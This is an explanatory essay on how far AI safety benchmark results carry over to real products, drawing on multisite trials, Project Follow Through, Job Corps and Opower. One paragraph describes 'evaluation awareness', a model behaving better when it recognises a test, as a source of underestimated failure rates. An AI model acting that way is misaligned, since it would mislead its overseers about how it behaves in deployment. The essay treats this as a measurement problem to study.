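# Carrying evaluation results to new settings: differences between sites and the external validity of AI safety benchmarks

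## What an average result says about one place

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley defined the term broadly in 1963, asking to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an experimenter can generalise an effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, quote them alongside the economist Charles Manski, whose stricter definition requires the outcomes of the treatment group to have the same distribution as the outcomes of an actual programme would have. Under either definition, the question of external validity arises whenever someone tests something in one place in order to use it in another, which is the purpose of most testing.

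AI developers usually compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A safety benchmark might count how many of a thousand harmful requests a system fulfils. Developers use such tests to choose a safety technique, which can be training, a filter or any other measure meant to reduce harmful behaviour, and then release the system to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, a small but relevant sample, and found that they were unsure how to address threats to external validity.

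Whether a flaw counts against external validity depends on what the testers claim to have measured. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. If the testers claim to measure what a model can do, a limit that cuts it off early makes the measurement inaccurate, which is a problem of internal validity. If they claim only to measure the model with this software and this token limit, the score may be correct, and anyone who wants to run the model with a higher limit has to work out whether the score still applies, which is a question of external validity.

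Evaluators of social programmes met this problem earlier and have better terms for it. A site is one place where people use a programme or system, such as a school district, a hospital, a utility, or an AI product with its own users. The effect at a site is the difference between what happened there with the intervention and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so evaluators randomly assign people to receive the programme or go without, compare the averages of the two groups, and repeat this at every site. The average effect is the mean of these differences over all tested sites. Site variation is the standard deviation of the true effect across sites, which researchers have estimated from past multisite trials. It can be large. *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Sources of Variation in Program Effects* (Weiss, Bloom and Brock, 2014)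 cites trials of American welfare-to-work programmes in 59 local offices, where the estimated effect on participants' earnings over two years ranged from a loss of $1,412 to a gain of $4,217.

Anyone who quotes a single average for such a programme treats it as a fixed package that is the same wherever people use it. Some programmes come close. Success for All, a reading programme in more than 1,400 American elementary schools, has a 27-page contract with each school that sets out what the school must do. Building Strong Families, which taught relationship skills to unmarried parents, fixed three components but let each site choose its curriculum and how to recruit couples, and evaluators found that the sites ran it quite differently. Implementation covers who delivers the intervention, how much of it they deliver, and what they change locally. Even with software, where every copy is identical,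 somebody still has to set the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer, decide which messages pass through it, and write the refusal that the user sees.

### Why the same thing works differently

Weiss and colleagues sort the immediate sources of site variation into clients, context and contrast. In their scheme the contrast causes the effect, while clients and context make it larger or smaller.

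An AI product's clients are its users. A filter against instructions for self-harm may prevent many harmful answers in a companion app popular with teenagers and almost none in a tool for tax accountants, because the accountants seldom ask for such instructions. But the obvious way to group clients can mislead. Weiss and colleagues imagine a preschool programme that helps boys but not girls because its effect depends on earlier aggressive behaviour, which is more common among boys. An evaluator who uses sex to predict the programme's effect in a town where sex and aggression are less closely linked will get the answer wrong.

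Context means the surroundings in which the programme runs, and theory often can't predict whether a given context will strengthen or weaken the programme's effect. A job-training programme may achieve nothing when unemployment is 20 percent, because there are too few openings, or when it is 5 percent, because its clients would have found work anyway. In the welfare-to-work data, effects were larger where unemployment was low, other things being equal. For an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software, the surroundings are the tools and accounts it can use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, of which 34 run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and 26 restrict the tools. A filter on an agent's written answers could score well under those conditions but miss the harm entirely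 in a product where the agent sends email and deletes files.

The contrast is the difference between what people receive with the programme and what they would otherwise get. Two programmes that set out to build good village schools in neighbouring countries show how much it can affect results. In Burkina Faso, BRIGHT raised maths and French scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, a substantial gain, while in Niger, IMAGINE had a negligible effect. In Burkina Faso, 60 percent of the comparison villages already had a school, compared with 99 percent in Niger, so BRIGHT raised enrolment by 20 percentage points and IMAGINE by only 4. Weiss and colleagues consider this perhaps the most compelling explanation, though they grant that many other factors might have contributed.

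The same arithmetic applies to a filter. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 12 percent of some set of requests, a good filter might lower that rate to 3 percent, an effect of 9 percentage points. Even a perfect filter could gain no more than 2 points in a chatbot whose training already holds the rate at 2 percent, so an operator can install the filter correctly and see hardly any effect. The effect can even be negative if the operator switches off a stricter filter to make room for the new one. Weiss and colleagues describe this problem in social programmes, where a new service often displaces an old one.

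### Ten products and an eleventh

Suppose a developer tests the same filter in ten products and measures how much it reduces the share of harmful answers in each. In this invented example, the reductions are 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 and −2 percentage points, with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 3.55. What should the operator of an eleventh product expect?

The figure that usually accompanies a mean is its 95% confidence interval:

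4.8 ± 2.26 × 3.55 × √(1/10), or 2.3 to 7.3 points.

(The multiplier 2.26 comes from Student's t distribution for ten observations.) This interval expresses uncertainty about the average. The whole of it lies above zero, and the developer may fairly claim that the filter works on average. The eleventh operator needs the prediction interval, the range in which the effect at one new site should fall:

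4.8 ± 2.26 × 3.55 × √(1 + 1/10), or −3.6 to 13.2 points.

The 1/10 under the root again represents uncertainty about the average, and the 1 represents how far the new product may differ from it. Testing more products shrinks only the 1/10. If the developer tried the filter in a thousand products and found the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.2 points either side of the mean, but the prediction interval would still run from roughly −2 to 12.

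Medical statisticians face this problem whenever they pool trials. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) describes the prediction interval as the region that should contain about 95 percent of the true study effects, and notes that the usual charts leave it out. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the expected share of comparable studies with benefit or with harm. By the same calculation, the filter has a little over a one in ten chance of making the eleventh product worse, which many operators will find easier to act on than an interval.

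The example assumes that the developer measured the ten effects without error. Raudenbush and Bloom (2015) warn in *Learning About and From Variation in Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials* that the spread of raw site estimates can greatly exaggerate the spread of true effects, because it also includes noise. Subtracting the variance due to noise corrects for this. If each of the ten figures had a standard error of 2 points, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects would be √(3.55² − 2²), or about 2.9 points. The prediction interval would be somewhat narrower but would still extend below zero. The extreme results among the 59 welfare offices are probably also partly due to chance.

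The calculation also assumes that effects follow a roughly normal distribution, which is hard to confirm with ten values. The label "95%" describes average performance over many repetitions, so it guarantees little about a single interval. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends caution even when that average is about right.

The most important assumption is that the eleventh product comes from the same population as the ten. Developers tend to try a filter first in products where the engineers are keen and the problem is bad, and no formula corrects for this selection by itself. The standard cautionary example is the home-energy company Opower, where results from the first ten sites poorly predicted results at the next 101.

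### Reweighting a score

An operator who knows how the new product differs from the tested ones can do better than take the average and hope. Suppose a benchmark contains two types of input, ordinary questions, on which a system fails 1 percent of the time, and manipulative ones, on which it fails 10 percent of the time. The benchmark's makers chose a mix of 95 percent ordinary and 5 percent manipulative, and so the system's score is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. In the operator's product the mix is 40 to 60. The expected failure rate there is 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 10% = 6.4%, more than four times the benchmark figure, although the system has not changed at all. In general,

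target rate = Σₓ P_target(x) × r(x),

where x runs over the input types, P_target(x) is the share of each type in the target setting, and r(x) is the failure rate on that type.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for AI safety scores. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the frequency of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 95.1 percent of requests for hateful content and 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content, but the sexual requests were about forty times as common in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting exposure is about 7 per 100,000 queries for hateful content and 900 per 100,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, and a higher one for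 violence, than its own formula yields.) The calculation uses requests from ChatGPT users to weight the failures of another company's model, and a request that a model fails to refuse does not necessarily lead to harm. Even so, it is a clear improvement on comparing refusal rates without considering how common each kind of request is.

Reweighting works only if r(x) is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim examine the corresponding assumption for causal effects. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group, and weight those effects by the ages of New Yorkers, who are older on average. This is sound if people of the same age respond alike in the two cities. Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond, but it is correlated with age, which does. If the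 two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs correcting. The researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which case they are in. They have to know why the cities differ, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call the problem causal rather than statistical.

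An operator who sorts inputs by topic has the same problem as the researchers who recorded language skill. Chemistry questions on a benchmark and in a product may come from quite different people, with different follow-ups in mind, and an unmeasured difference of this kind changes r(x) while the label x stays the same. Context can also change r(x), since a model that refuses a request on its own may comply with it at the end of a long conversation. Users also rephrase whatever the filter blocks, so the mix of inputs depends on the intervention under study. Pearl and Bareinboim show that fixed weights give the wrong answer in such a case.

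A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, whether or not it says so, that someone is testing it. Schools and hospitals do not present this difficulty in quite the same form. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the same input has a different failure rate on the benchmark than in production, and sorting inputs by content cannot correct for the difference. For example, if the model fails on 15 percent of manipulative inputs in the product instead of 10 percent, its overall failure rate there becomes 9.4 percent, and the operator's reweighted estimate of 6.4 percent is about a third too low.

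*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reports that prediction intervals built on the assumption that sites differ only in their measured characteristics could not account for the differences between sites. It also reports that the size of the measured difference between two sites helps to predict the size of the unmeasured difference, and that intervals built on this relationship were reliable and considerably shorter.

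### Rate, direction and ranking

A benchmark can still be useful after its prediction of 6.4 percent fails, because people use tests to learn different things. They may want to know how often a failure occurs, whether a change makes it more or less common, or how systems rank by how seldom they fail. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarises work by Egami and Hartman, who draw part of this distinction for experiments when they separate generalising an effect from generalising its sign. In the ten products, the sign of the filter's effect was far easier to predict than its size, because the filter helped in nine of them, but by anywhere from 1 to 9 points.

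A different mix of inputs can change which of two systems fails less often, as well as how often each fails. If one system fails less than another on every type of input, it fails less under any mix, provided the failure rates carry over. But the system from the reweighting example, with its rates of 1 percent on ordinary inputs and 10 percent on manipulative ones, might be compared with a rival whose rates are 2 and 5 percent. The rival does worse on the benchmark's mix, failing 2.15 percent of the time against 1.45, but better in the product, failing 3.8 percent of the time against 6.4. The order reverses once manipulative inputs exceed a sixth of the total. If the rival is the same system after a safety technique has been applied, the benchmark also gets the direction of the technique's effect wrong, and a developer relying on it would discard as harmful a technique that cuts failures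 in the product by two fifths.

Benchmarks can disagree about which models are safer even before their results are applied to a new setting. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three agent-safety benchmarks, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and found that they rank the same 18 models differently. The paper points out that the benchmarks measure different behaviours, so the disagreement does not discredit any of them, but a description of one model as "safer" is incomplete unless it names the behaviour. Two measures of compliance with harmful requests agreed more closely: AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with a measure of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards). With 19 models and a single run of each, however, the 95% interval for that correlation was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

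### Who should use the average

The average is the right figure for a planner who must choose one policy for all sites. If a company owns all ten products and can only switch the filter on everywhere or nowhere, switching it on yields an average gain of 4.8 points. The planner must still decide what to average over. Raudenbush and Bloom distinguish the mean over sites, which counts each site once, from the mean over persons, which gives large sites more weight. Suppose the product where the filter did harm has as many users as the other nine combined, and those nine are equal in size. The average over users is then 1.8 points, and a planner who cares more about people than products should use that figure.

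Raudenbush and Bloom call the average a valuable summary if sites vary little, and a much less useful guide if they vary greatly. This variation matters most to the operator of a single product, because users of the one product where the filter did not help gain nothing from its success on the other nine. *Randomised trials in context* sets out the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright's argument that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it, but that the claim that it will help people elsewhere needs separate evidence. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, she and the economist Angus Deaton argue that a trial's estimates apply only to the trial sample until someone justifies extending them. Their example, which the commentary *The average treatment effect* takes up, is a classroom innovation that succeeds on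 average over a set of schools. A school deciding whether to adopt it may learn more from the result at one school with a similar intake than from the average over all of them.

This is good advice, but the ten products show its limit. An operator whose product closely resembles the one with the result of −2 should examine that case closely. But −2 is a single noisy measurement, and Raudenbush and Bloom describe the standard correction, which pulls each site's estimate towards the overall mean in proportion to its unreliability. With a standard error of 2 points, the product's own result gets a weight of 0.68 and the average gets 0.32, so the best estimate for the worst product is about +0.2. The filter probably had no effect on that product, rather than a harmful one. For an untested eleventh product about which nobody knows anything relevant, the average remains the best single guess, though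 it could be off by several points in either direction.

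## Project Follow Through: the same teaching model in different towns

Project Follow Through was an American federal programme that compared ways of teaching poor children from kindergarten to third grade. The government launched it in September 1967 with 40 pilot projects. A study of four New York schools had found that children soon lost what they had gained in Head Start, the federal preschool programme, and Follow Through was meant to preserve those gains. Officials expected about $120 million and as many as 200,000 children the following year. When the budget shrank to $15 million, they decided to turn the programme into an experiment to find out which kind of teaching worked.

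Robert Egbert, the first director of Follow Through, and Marijane England recount the programme's history in *Follow Through*, a volume of conference papers edited by Ramp and Pederson (1992). Officials called the design planned variation: sponsors, mostly universities and research centres, each offered a teaching model, and every district chose a model and worked with its sponsor to put it into practice. In 1972 the programme enrolled 84,000 children in 173 projects, and at one time it had more than 20 sponsors.

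To compare the models, the evaluators had to treat each one as a package. The models were neither fixed nor uniform in 1968, although Egbert and England write that some of the people involved in the evaluation thought of a model as "completely static, and uniformly implemented". Bank Street College had developed its approach over several decades, but Direct Instruction, the model of Siegfried Engelmann and Wesley Becker, existed only in part, and only for a child's first year of preschool or kindergarten. The sponsors kept developing their models while districts were using them. In *The Direct Instruction Follow Through Model*, Engelmann, Becker and colleagues (1988) later summed up theirs as teaching more in less time and controlling the details of what happens, which makes it closer to a package than most teaching is.

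The evaluation compared 13 teaching models with ordinary schooling. More than 20,000 pupils were taught under the models over four years. Abt Associates, a research firm that had neither designed the study nor collected the data, published the analysis in April 1977. Pupils took the Metropolitan Achievement Test, which covers reading, language and mathematics, and Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. They also answered questions about their self-image and whether they felt responsible for their own successes and failures. Because nobody had randomly assigned children or districts to models, the analysts adjusted statistically for differences between Follow Through pupils and the comparison pupils. They sorted the models into three groups, "basic skills", "cognitive/conceptual" and "affective/cognitive", and concluded that those emphasising basic skills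 did best. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, had already warned that flaws in the experiment's design and implementation would limit the reliability of any such conclusion.

### The critics and the sponsors

In *No Simple Answer* (March 1978), House, Glass and colleagues summarised a critique that the Ford Foundation had paid for. They rejected the ranking of models but accepted what they considered the study's major finding, that an approach's effectiveness varied greatly between school districts. The best approach in one place might be the worst in another. They wrote that local teachers, schools, neighbourhoods and homes influenced achievement far more than whatever the label "basic skills" captured. If that is right, a school board in an untested town learns little from knowing which model ranked first.

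The critics also thought the label "basic" was misleading, because nearly all the models taught reading, writing and arithmetic. The "cognitive" models put just as much weight on reading with comprehension and solving everyday problems with numbers. The "basic" models concentrated on mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, and so did the tests. No test required a child to read aloud, write a story or turn an ordinary problem into numbers. This favoured the "basic" models, much as a benchmark made up of one kind of attack favours a filter designed against that attack. The critics considered the Metropolitan a good choice among standard achievement tests, but Raven's was closer to an intelligence test and insensitive to teaching, and the measures of self-image correlated poorly with one another.

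House and colleagues also question the ranking on statistical grounds. Abt's method let the number of pupils in a model affect how good it appeared, and removing this effect changed the order. This can happen, for instance, when analysts count statistically significant results, because a small difference reaches significance more easily in a large group. Abt's test for differences between the models also favoured the basic-skills group. House and colleagues ran other analyses, which they call equally defensible, and found no reliable differences, though they grant that the truth may lie somewhere between their result and Abt's. No adjustment could make up for initial differences between the children, and the usual one tends to count against programmes with more disadvantaged pupils.

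These objections weaken the claim that basic-skills models were better, but they don't show that all 13 models were equally good. The Abt analysts published a response in *Phi Delta Kappan* later in 1978, and Bereiter and Kurland returned to the results in *A constructive look at follow through results* (1981). The sponsors of Direct Instruction, whose pupils had the best scores, had already made their case to the government. *The Ultimate Rejection of Follow Through Data* (Engelmann, 2006) reproduces letters that Engelmann and Becker exchanged in late 1977 with Rosemary Wilson, then the programme's director. Wilson had refused to recommend their model for national dissemination because no approach, theirs included, had been effective in every project that tried it.

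Becker and Engelmann replied that some of this inconsistency came from counting Grand Rapids as a Direct Instruction site for two groups of pupils. The director there had different ideas about what and how to teach, and the sponsors had broken with the district in spring 1973. Its pupils scored half a standard deviation below the average of the other Direct Instruction sites that began in kindergarten. An estimate of how the lessons affect children who receive them should exclude Grand Rapids. But a school board that wants to predict what will happen if it adopts the model should include it, because the board's own director may also want to teach differently. The sponsors wrote in the same letter that no site had fully implemented the model, so excluding every district with incomplete implementation would have left them with no results.

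They also objected that Wilson had confused variation in the programme with variation in the comparison groups. Equally good teaching has a smaller effect where similar pupils do well without it, just as IMAGINE added little in Niger, where nearly every comparison village already had a school. This is a good reason not to take uneven effects as proof of uneven teaching. But a school board in a town where the effect is small still gets little for its money.

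The sponsors preferred to judge models by absolute scores. Even with Grand Rapids included, their pupils were between a quarter and a full standard deviation ahead of other sponsors' pupils in reading, language, mathematics and spelling. A board can use absolute scores to see whether its children are at grade level, which matters to parents, but the scores also reflect what the children knew before they started and anything else that changed in the district. *Increased Student Achievement in Reading* (Meyer, 1983) describes a rural Follow Through district where the share of second-graders reading at or above grade level rose from 28.5 percent to 88.2 percent between 1965 and 1980. The paper discusses the order in which the district taught reading, the sponsor's involvement and the programme's monitoring. A district that bought only the lessons might not get the same rise.

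### How much effects vary from site to site

Follow Through could not show how much of the variation between towns was real, because its comparison pupils might have matched the programme's pupils well in one town and badly in another. Weiss, Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary*, avoided this problem by reanalysing 15 trials that randomly assigned individuals within each site. The trials had between 9 and almost 300 sites, and between about 1,400 and 69,000 participants. For each programme they estimated the average effect and how much it varied between sites. Some of their results are below, with effects on reading in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

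| Programme | Outcome | Average effect | Site variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After School Reading Program | Reading score | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Charter middle schools, second year | Reading score | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| New York's small high schools | On track to graduate after ninth grade | +10.3 points | 15.3 points |
| New York's small high schools | Graduated in four years | +6.7 points | 11.5 points |

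The after-school programme had almost no effect on reading at most of its sites, so it would probably have little effect at a new site. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but free of many district rules, also had an average effect close to zero, but some helped their pupils and others held them back. New York's small high schools worked well on average, but if their effects follow a normal distribution, about one in four made its pupils less likely to be on track after ninth grade.

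Some programmes have large and consistent effects. Career Academies, which run inside ordinary high schools, raised participants' earnings by $1,883 a year, or 11 percent, over the first four years of follow-up, and by $2,313 a year over the next four. Weiss and colleagues found no statistically detectable variation between sites, but the trial included only nine schools and could easily have missed a moderate amount of variation.

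To explain why some programmes vary more than others, they look mainly at the contrast. If S₁ is the amount of some service that participants receive at a site, and S₀ the amount that the control group receives there, the contrast is S₁ − S₀, and across sites

Var(S₁ − S₀) = Var(S₁) + Var(S₀) − 2 Cov(S₁, S₀).

The contrast varies little if S₁ and S₀ rise and fall together. An after-school mathematics programme in the sample increased formal after-school instruction from 11.4 to 59.8 hours a year, but pupils in both groups also had about 162 hours of mathematics during the school day. The quality of those 162 hours differed between schools, but it affected both groups alike and so cancelled out. Pupils at a small high school spend the whole day there, while the control group attends other schools, so much less of the variation in school quality cancels out. A loosely specified programme also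 increases Var(S₁). The charter schools had no common curriculum or way of choosing teachers, whereas the after-school reading programme used a tightly prescribed version of Success for All.

Weiss and colleagues came up with some of these explanations after seeing the results and illustrate each with a single example, so the explanations are hypotheses. By their reasoning, Follow Through's effects should have varied a good deal, because a model could shape a child's classroom teaching for four years and the sponsors were still working out what that teaching should be.

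Some of the apparent variation between places comes from individual teachers. Tennessee STAR, an experiment on class size, was unusual in randomly assigning both pupils and teachers to smaller or regular classes. Across schools, the effect of smaller classes had a standard deviation of 0.26 in mathematics and 0.23 in reading. These figures fell to 0.16 and 0.09 when Weiss and colleagues removed the variation caused by some classes happening to get better teachers. A school that did unusually well with small classes may therefore have had a good teacher in the small class that year, and another school could copy everything else without getting the same result.

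These figures allow a rough check on the Follow Through ranking. With 173 projects and more than 20 sponsors, each model had about eight districts on average. Suppose each model's effect varied between districts as much as that of charter schools, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The average over eight districts would have a standard error of 0.16/√8, or 0.057, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.08. Even with perfect tests and perfectly matched comparison pupils, two models would have to differ by about 0.17 before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance in which towns had chosen them.

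Becker and Engelmann reported a lead of a quarter to a full standard deviation. This is larger than 0.17, but it is a lead in absolute scores, which differ more between schools than effects do. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 percent of the variance in high-school test scores lies between schools. At 15 percent, the standard deviation between schools is about 0.39, and the gap needed between two models rises from 0.17 to about 0.4. High schools are an imperfect guide to primary schools in poor districts, but these figures suggest that luck in the choice of towns could explain a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation and is unlikely to explain a full one.

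Even a correct ranking would leave a school board quite unsure which model would do better in its own town. If one model were 0.17 better than another on average, and the effects of both varied independently between towns with a standard deviation of 0.16, the model with the lower average would still do better in more than one town in five. House and colleagues were right to warn boards against relying on the ranking, but they went too far in suggesting that the choice of model hardly mattered. A board with no other information should still pick the model with the higher average.

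### When a good result comes from a weak site

A board can go wrong by ignoring the averages and copying whichever district got the best results. The Job Corps, a federal programme that gives job training and other services to disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24, shows why. In the mid-1990s, a national study randomly assigned eligible applicants at each of about 100 centres to the Job Corps or to a control group. Hong, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data on 10,001 of them in *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness*. Four years after assignment, the Job Corps group earned about $13 a week more on average than the control group, and the standard deviation of the effect between centres was about $23.

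The centres with the largest effects were not necessarily the best run, because a centre's effect also depends on its town and its clients. A mediocre centre can have a large effect in a town where young people can't get training anywhere else, and an excellent one may add very little where good alternatives exist. A skilled centre may also have only an ordinary effect if its clients face unusually severe difficulties. This distinction mattered to the centres because the Department of Labor was ending and reopening 10 to 15 of their contracts each year.

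Hong and colleagues used the control group to separate the quality of a centre from its circumstances. Control-group earnings reflect the local job market, the alternative programmes and applicants' difficulties, including things nobody measured. The researchers first estimated average control-group earnings at each site, taking account of applicants' age, sex, ethnicity and work history. They then compared each centre's effect with the effect they would expect at a site with similar applicants and similar control-group earnings. They used the difference as their estimate of how effective the centre itself was.

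The correlation between the unadjusted effects and these adjusted estimates was only 0.62. Some centres with the largest unadjusted effects were below average for their circumstances. Real differences between centres remained, with a standard deviation of about $21 a week, so local conditions do not explain all the variation. Most of the change came from adjusting for the applicants' recorded characteristics. Adding the control group's earnings changed the estimates very little (the two adjusted versions correlate at 0.98).

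The method assumes that no unmeasured local condition changes what people gain from the programme without also affecting the control group's earnings. That could fail if, for example, a centre's trainees depended on a bus route that made no difference to anyone else. Some sites also had very few people in the study, as few as 27, so the estimates for individual centres are uncertain. With those reservations, the unadjusted effect is the better guide to where the Job Corps is worth funding, and the adjusted estimate is the better guide to which centre others should copy. A centre can have a positive effect and still be below average for its circumstances. Closing it would take away a service local people cannot get elsewhere, but another centre would be a better model.

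## Opower: the first ten sites and the next 101

Districts in Follow Through chose their own teaching models, and nobody can now say how much those choices affected the results. Trials of a programme from the home-energy company Opower offer clearer evidence. Opower sells electric utilities the Home Energy Report, a two-page letter they mail to customers. The first page compares a household's electricity use with that of the 100 nearest homes of similar size, and the second usually gives tips for saving energy. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) examined how well the first ten trials predicted the results of the other 101. Each trial counts as a site, so a utility that later extended the letters to another group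 of customers appears more than once.

Few programmes vary as little between sites as Opower's. The letters have the same design everywhere, and Allcott adjusted for the main difference, how often they arrive. Households get them unless they call the utility to cancel, which only about 0.6 percent did in the first year. The trials are also large enough to tell real variation between sites from noise. First-year savings ranged from 0.50 to 2.63 percent of electricity use, with a standard deviation across sites of 0.45 percentage points, while the average standard error at a single site was 0.18 points. An earlier federal study of job training had about 270 people per site, too few to rule out that the training had the same effect everywhere, although economists had suspected for decades that its centres were unrepresentative.

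### The forecast

Allcott had individual records for the 508,000 households at the first ten sites. He started with twelve characteristics that might affect a household's savings and kept the four that clearly did. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than homes without it, and homes with a pool saved about 0.6 points more than homes without one. Larger homes and households whose first letter showed them using more than their neighbours also saved more.

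He then used these four characteristics to predict the average effect at the later sites, in two ways. The linear method starts from the average effect at the first ten sites and corrects it for each difference in characteristics:

predicted effect = average effect at first ten sites + Σₖ αₖ × (later meanₖ − early meanₖ),

where αₖ is the extra saving that goes with characteristic k. The second method reweights the early households until their average characteristics match those of the later sites, much as an operator might reweight a benchmark score.

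| | First-year saving |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, linear prediction | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, reweighted prediction | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The predictions were 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points too high, overstating the savings by about a half and a third respectively. In a programme covering every large American utility, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. As late as 2014, a magazine article credited Opower with savings of "around 2 percent".

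The linear adjustment did worse than no adjustment. More of the later homes had electric heating, so the formula raised the forecast by about 0.24 points, but the true effect was lower. The adjustment also did worse when Allcott predicted each of the first ten sites from the other nine. The plain average missed by 0.33 points on average, and the adjusted prediction missed by 0.46. Electric heating was associated with larger savings among the early households, but the sites also differed in other ways that mattered more and had the opposite effect.

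How much the error mattered depends on who was using the forecast. The first ten sites, weighted equally, had a mean effect of 1.74 percent and a standard deviation of 0.40. The 95% confidence interval for the average therefore runs from about 1.45 to 2.03, well above the later average of 1.26. A regulator who used it to plan a national programme would have badly overestimated the effect. The prediction interval for one new site runs from about 0.8 to 2.7, and a single utility's effect would usually have fallen within it. But even this interval was too optimistic. If the later effects follow a normal distribution, about one site in seven fell below 0.8, compared with the one in forty that the interval implies.

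### Who went first

Allcott calls the problem site selection bias, which arises when the chance that a site adopts or tests a programme is related to how well the programme works there. Let τₛ(x) be the average effect at site s on households with recorded characteristics x, and let Dₛ be 1 if site s is among those tested and 0 if it is not. Carrying a result from one site to another requires τₛ(x) to be the same at both, which is rarely plausible. Carrying results from many sites to many others requires only that

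E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 1] = E[τₛ(x) | Dₛ = 0],

so sites may differ as long as the differences average out. They will if someone draws a large number of sites at random. Opower's founders instead approached between 50 and 100 utilities and worked with the first ten that agreed.

Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers were more likely to sign up, and those customers also responded more strongly to the letters. Investor-owned utilities have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and most did not join until the early trials had succeeded and states had tightened their conservation rules. Their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of cooperatives and other non-profit utilities, other things being equal, perhaps because they took less notice of letters from the company.

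Many utilities also started with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save and look worse when compared with their neighbours. Each new group of customers at the same utility saved about 0.09 percentage points less than the group before it. The drop shrinks to 0.06 when Allcott accounts for how much electricity the groups used.

Only the targeting of heavy users was deliberate. Opower's president told Allcott that at first neither the company nor the utilities knew whether the programme would work at scale, let alone where it would work best. Early results can therefore be too good even when nobody deliberately picks the best sites. In an even earlier experiment, researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

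Sites that started a year later saved 0.17 points less on average. The recorded characteristics of the utilities explain just under a third of this decline. Allcott found that neither the recession nor less frequent letters accounted for the decline. Most of it therefore comes from something nobody measured, so adjusting for recorded characteristics cannot remove it.

The direction of the bias can also change as a programme grows. By 2013 investor-owned utilities made up about three quarters of Opower's partners but only a fifth of large American utilities, so ownership now biased the sample's average effect downward. Income and environmentalism still biased it upward, by a larger amount. The plain average of all 111 sites implies national savings of $1.80 billion in the first year, and adjusting for the characteristics of the utilities lowers this to $1.45 billion, or about 1.05 percent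 of household spending on electricity.

### Why more households would not have helped

The average effect at the first ten sites had a standard error of 0.06 points. With a hundred times as many households at the same sites, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.006, but the reweighted forecast would still have been 0.41 points too high, because adding households reduces only the noise within each site.

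Bad luck in which ten sites came first doesn't explain the error well either. After removing noise, the standard deviation of the effect between sites is about 0.42 points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically miss the overall average by 0.42/√10, or 0.13 points. The actual error was about three times as large.

Allcott tested whether evaluators would do better to give up randomisation and collect cheaper data from many more utilities. He compared electricity use before and after the letters at the first ten sites, allowing for the weather, and estimated a saving of 2.92 percent. The randomised trials had found 1.67 percent. A utility would have learned more from other utilities' trials, despite their bias, than from a simple before-and-after comparison of its own customers.

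### When extrapolation did well

Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018), in *From Local to Global*, studied the same problem with sites that had not volunteered. Many parents want at least one boy and one girl, so couples whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third. Since the sex of a child is close to random, census records from any country can be analyzed like the results of an experiment. They used 142 censuses from 61 countries, covering almost 12 million married women aged 21 to 35. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the probability of a third by about 4 percentage points. The effect was close to zero in much of sub-Saharan Africa, presumably because most couples there had a third child anyway. It was larger in richer countries with better-educated mothers.

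They predicted the effect in each census from every other census and looked at what made the predictions fail. When two settings were alike in the recorded characteristics, the average error was close to zero. The error grew quickly as the settings became less alike. A difference of one standard deviation in mothers' education, income per head or any of several other characteristics added 5 to 10 percentage points to the error, which is more than the average effect. For the probability of a third child, differences in mothers' age and in the country's fertility rate predicted the error best, and geographical distance predicted it poorly.

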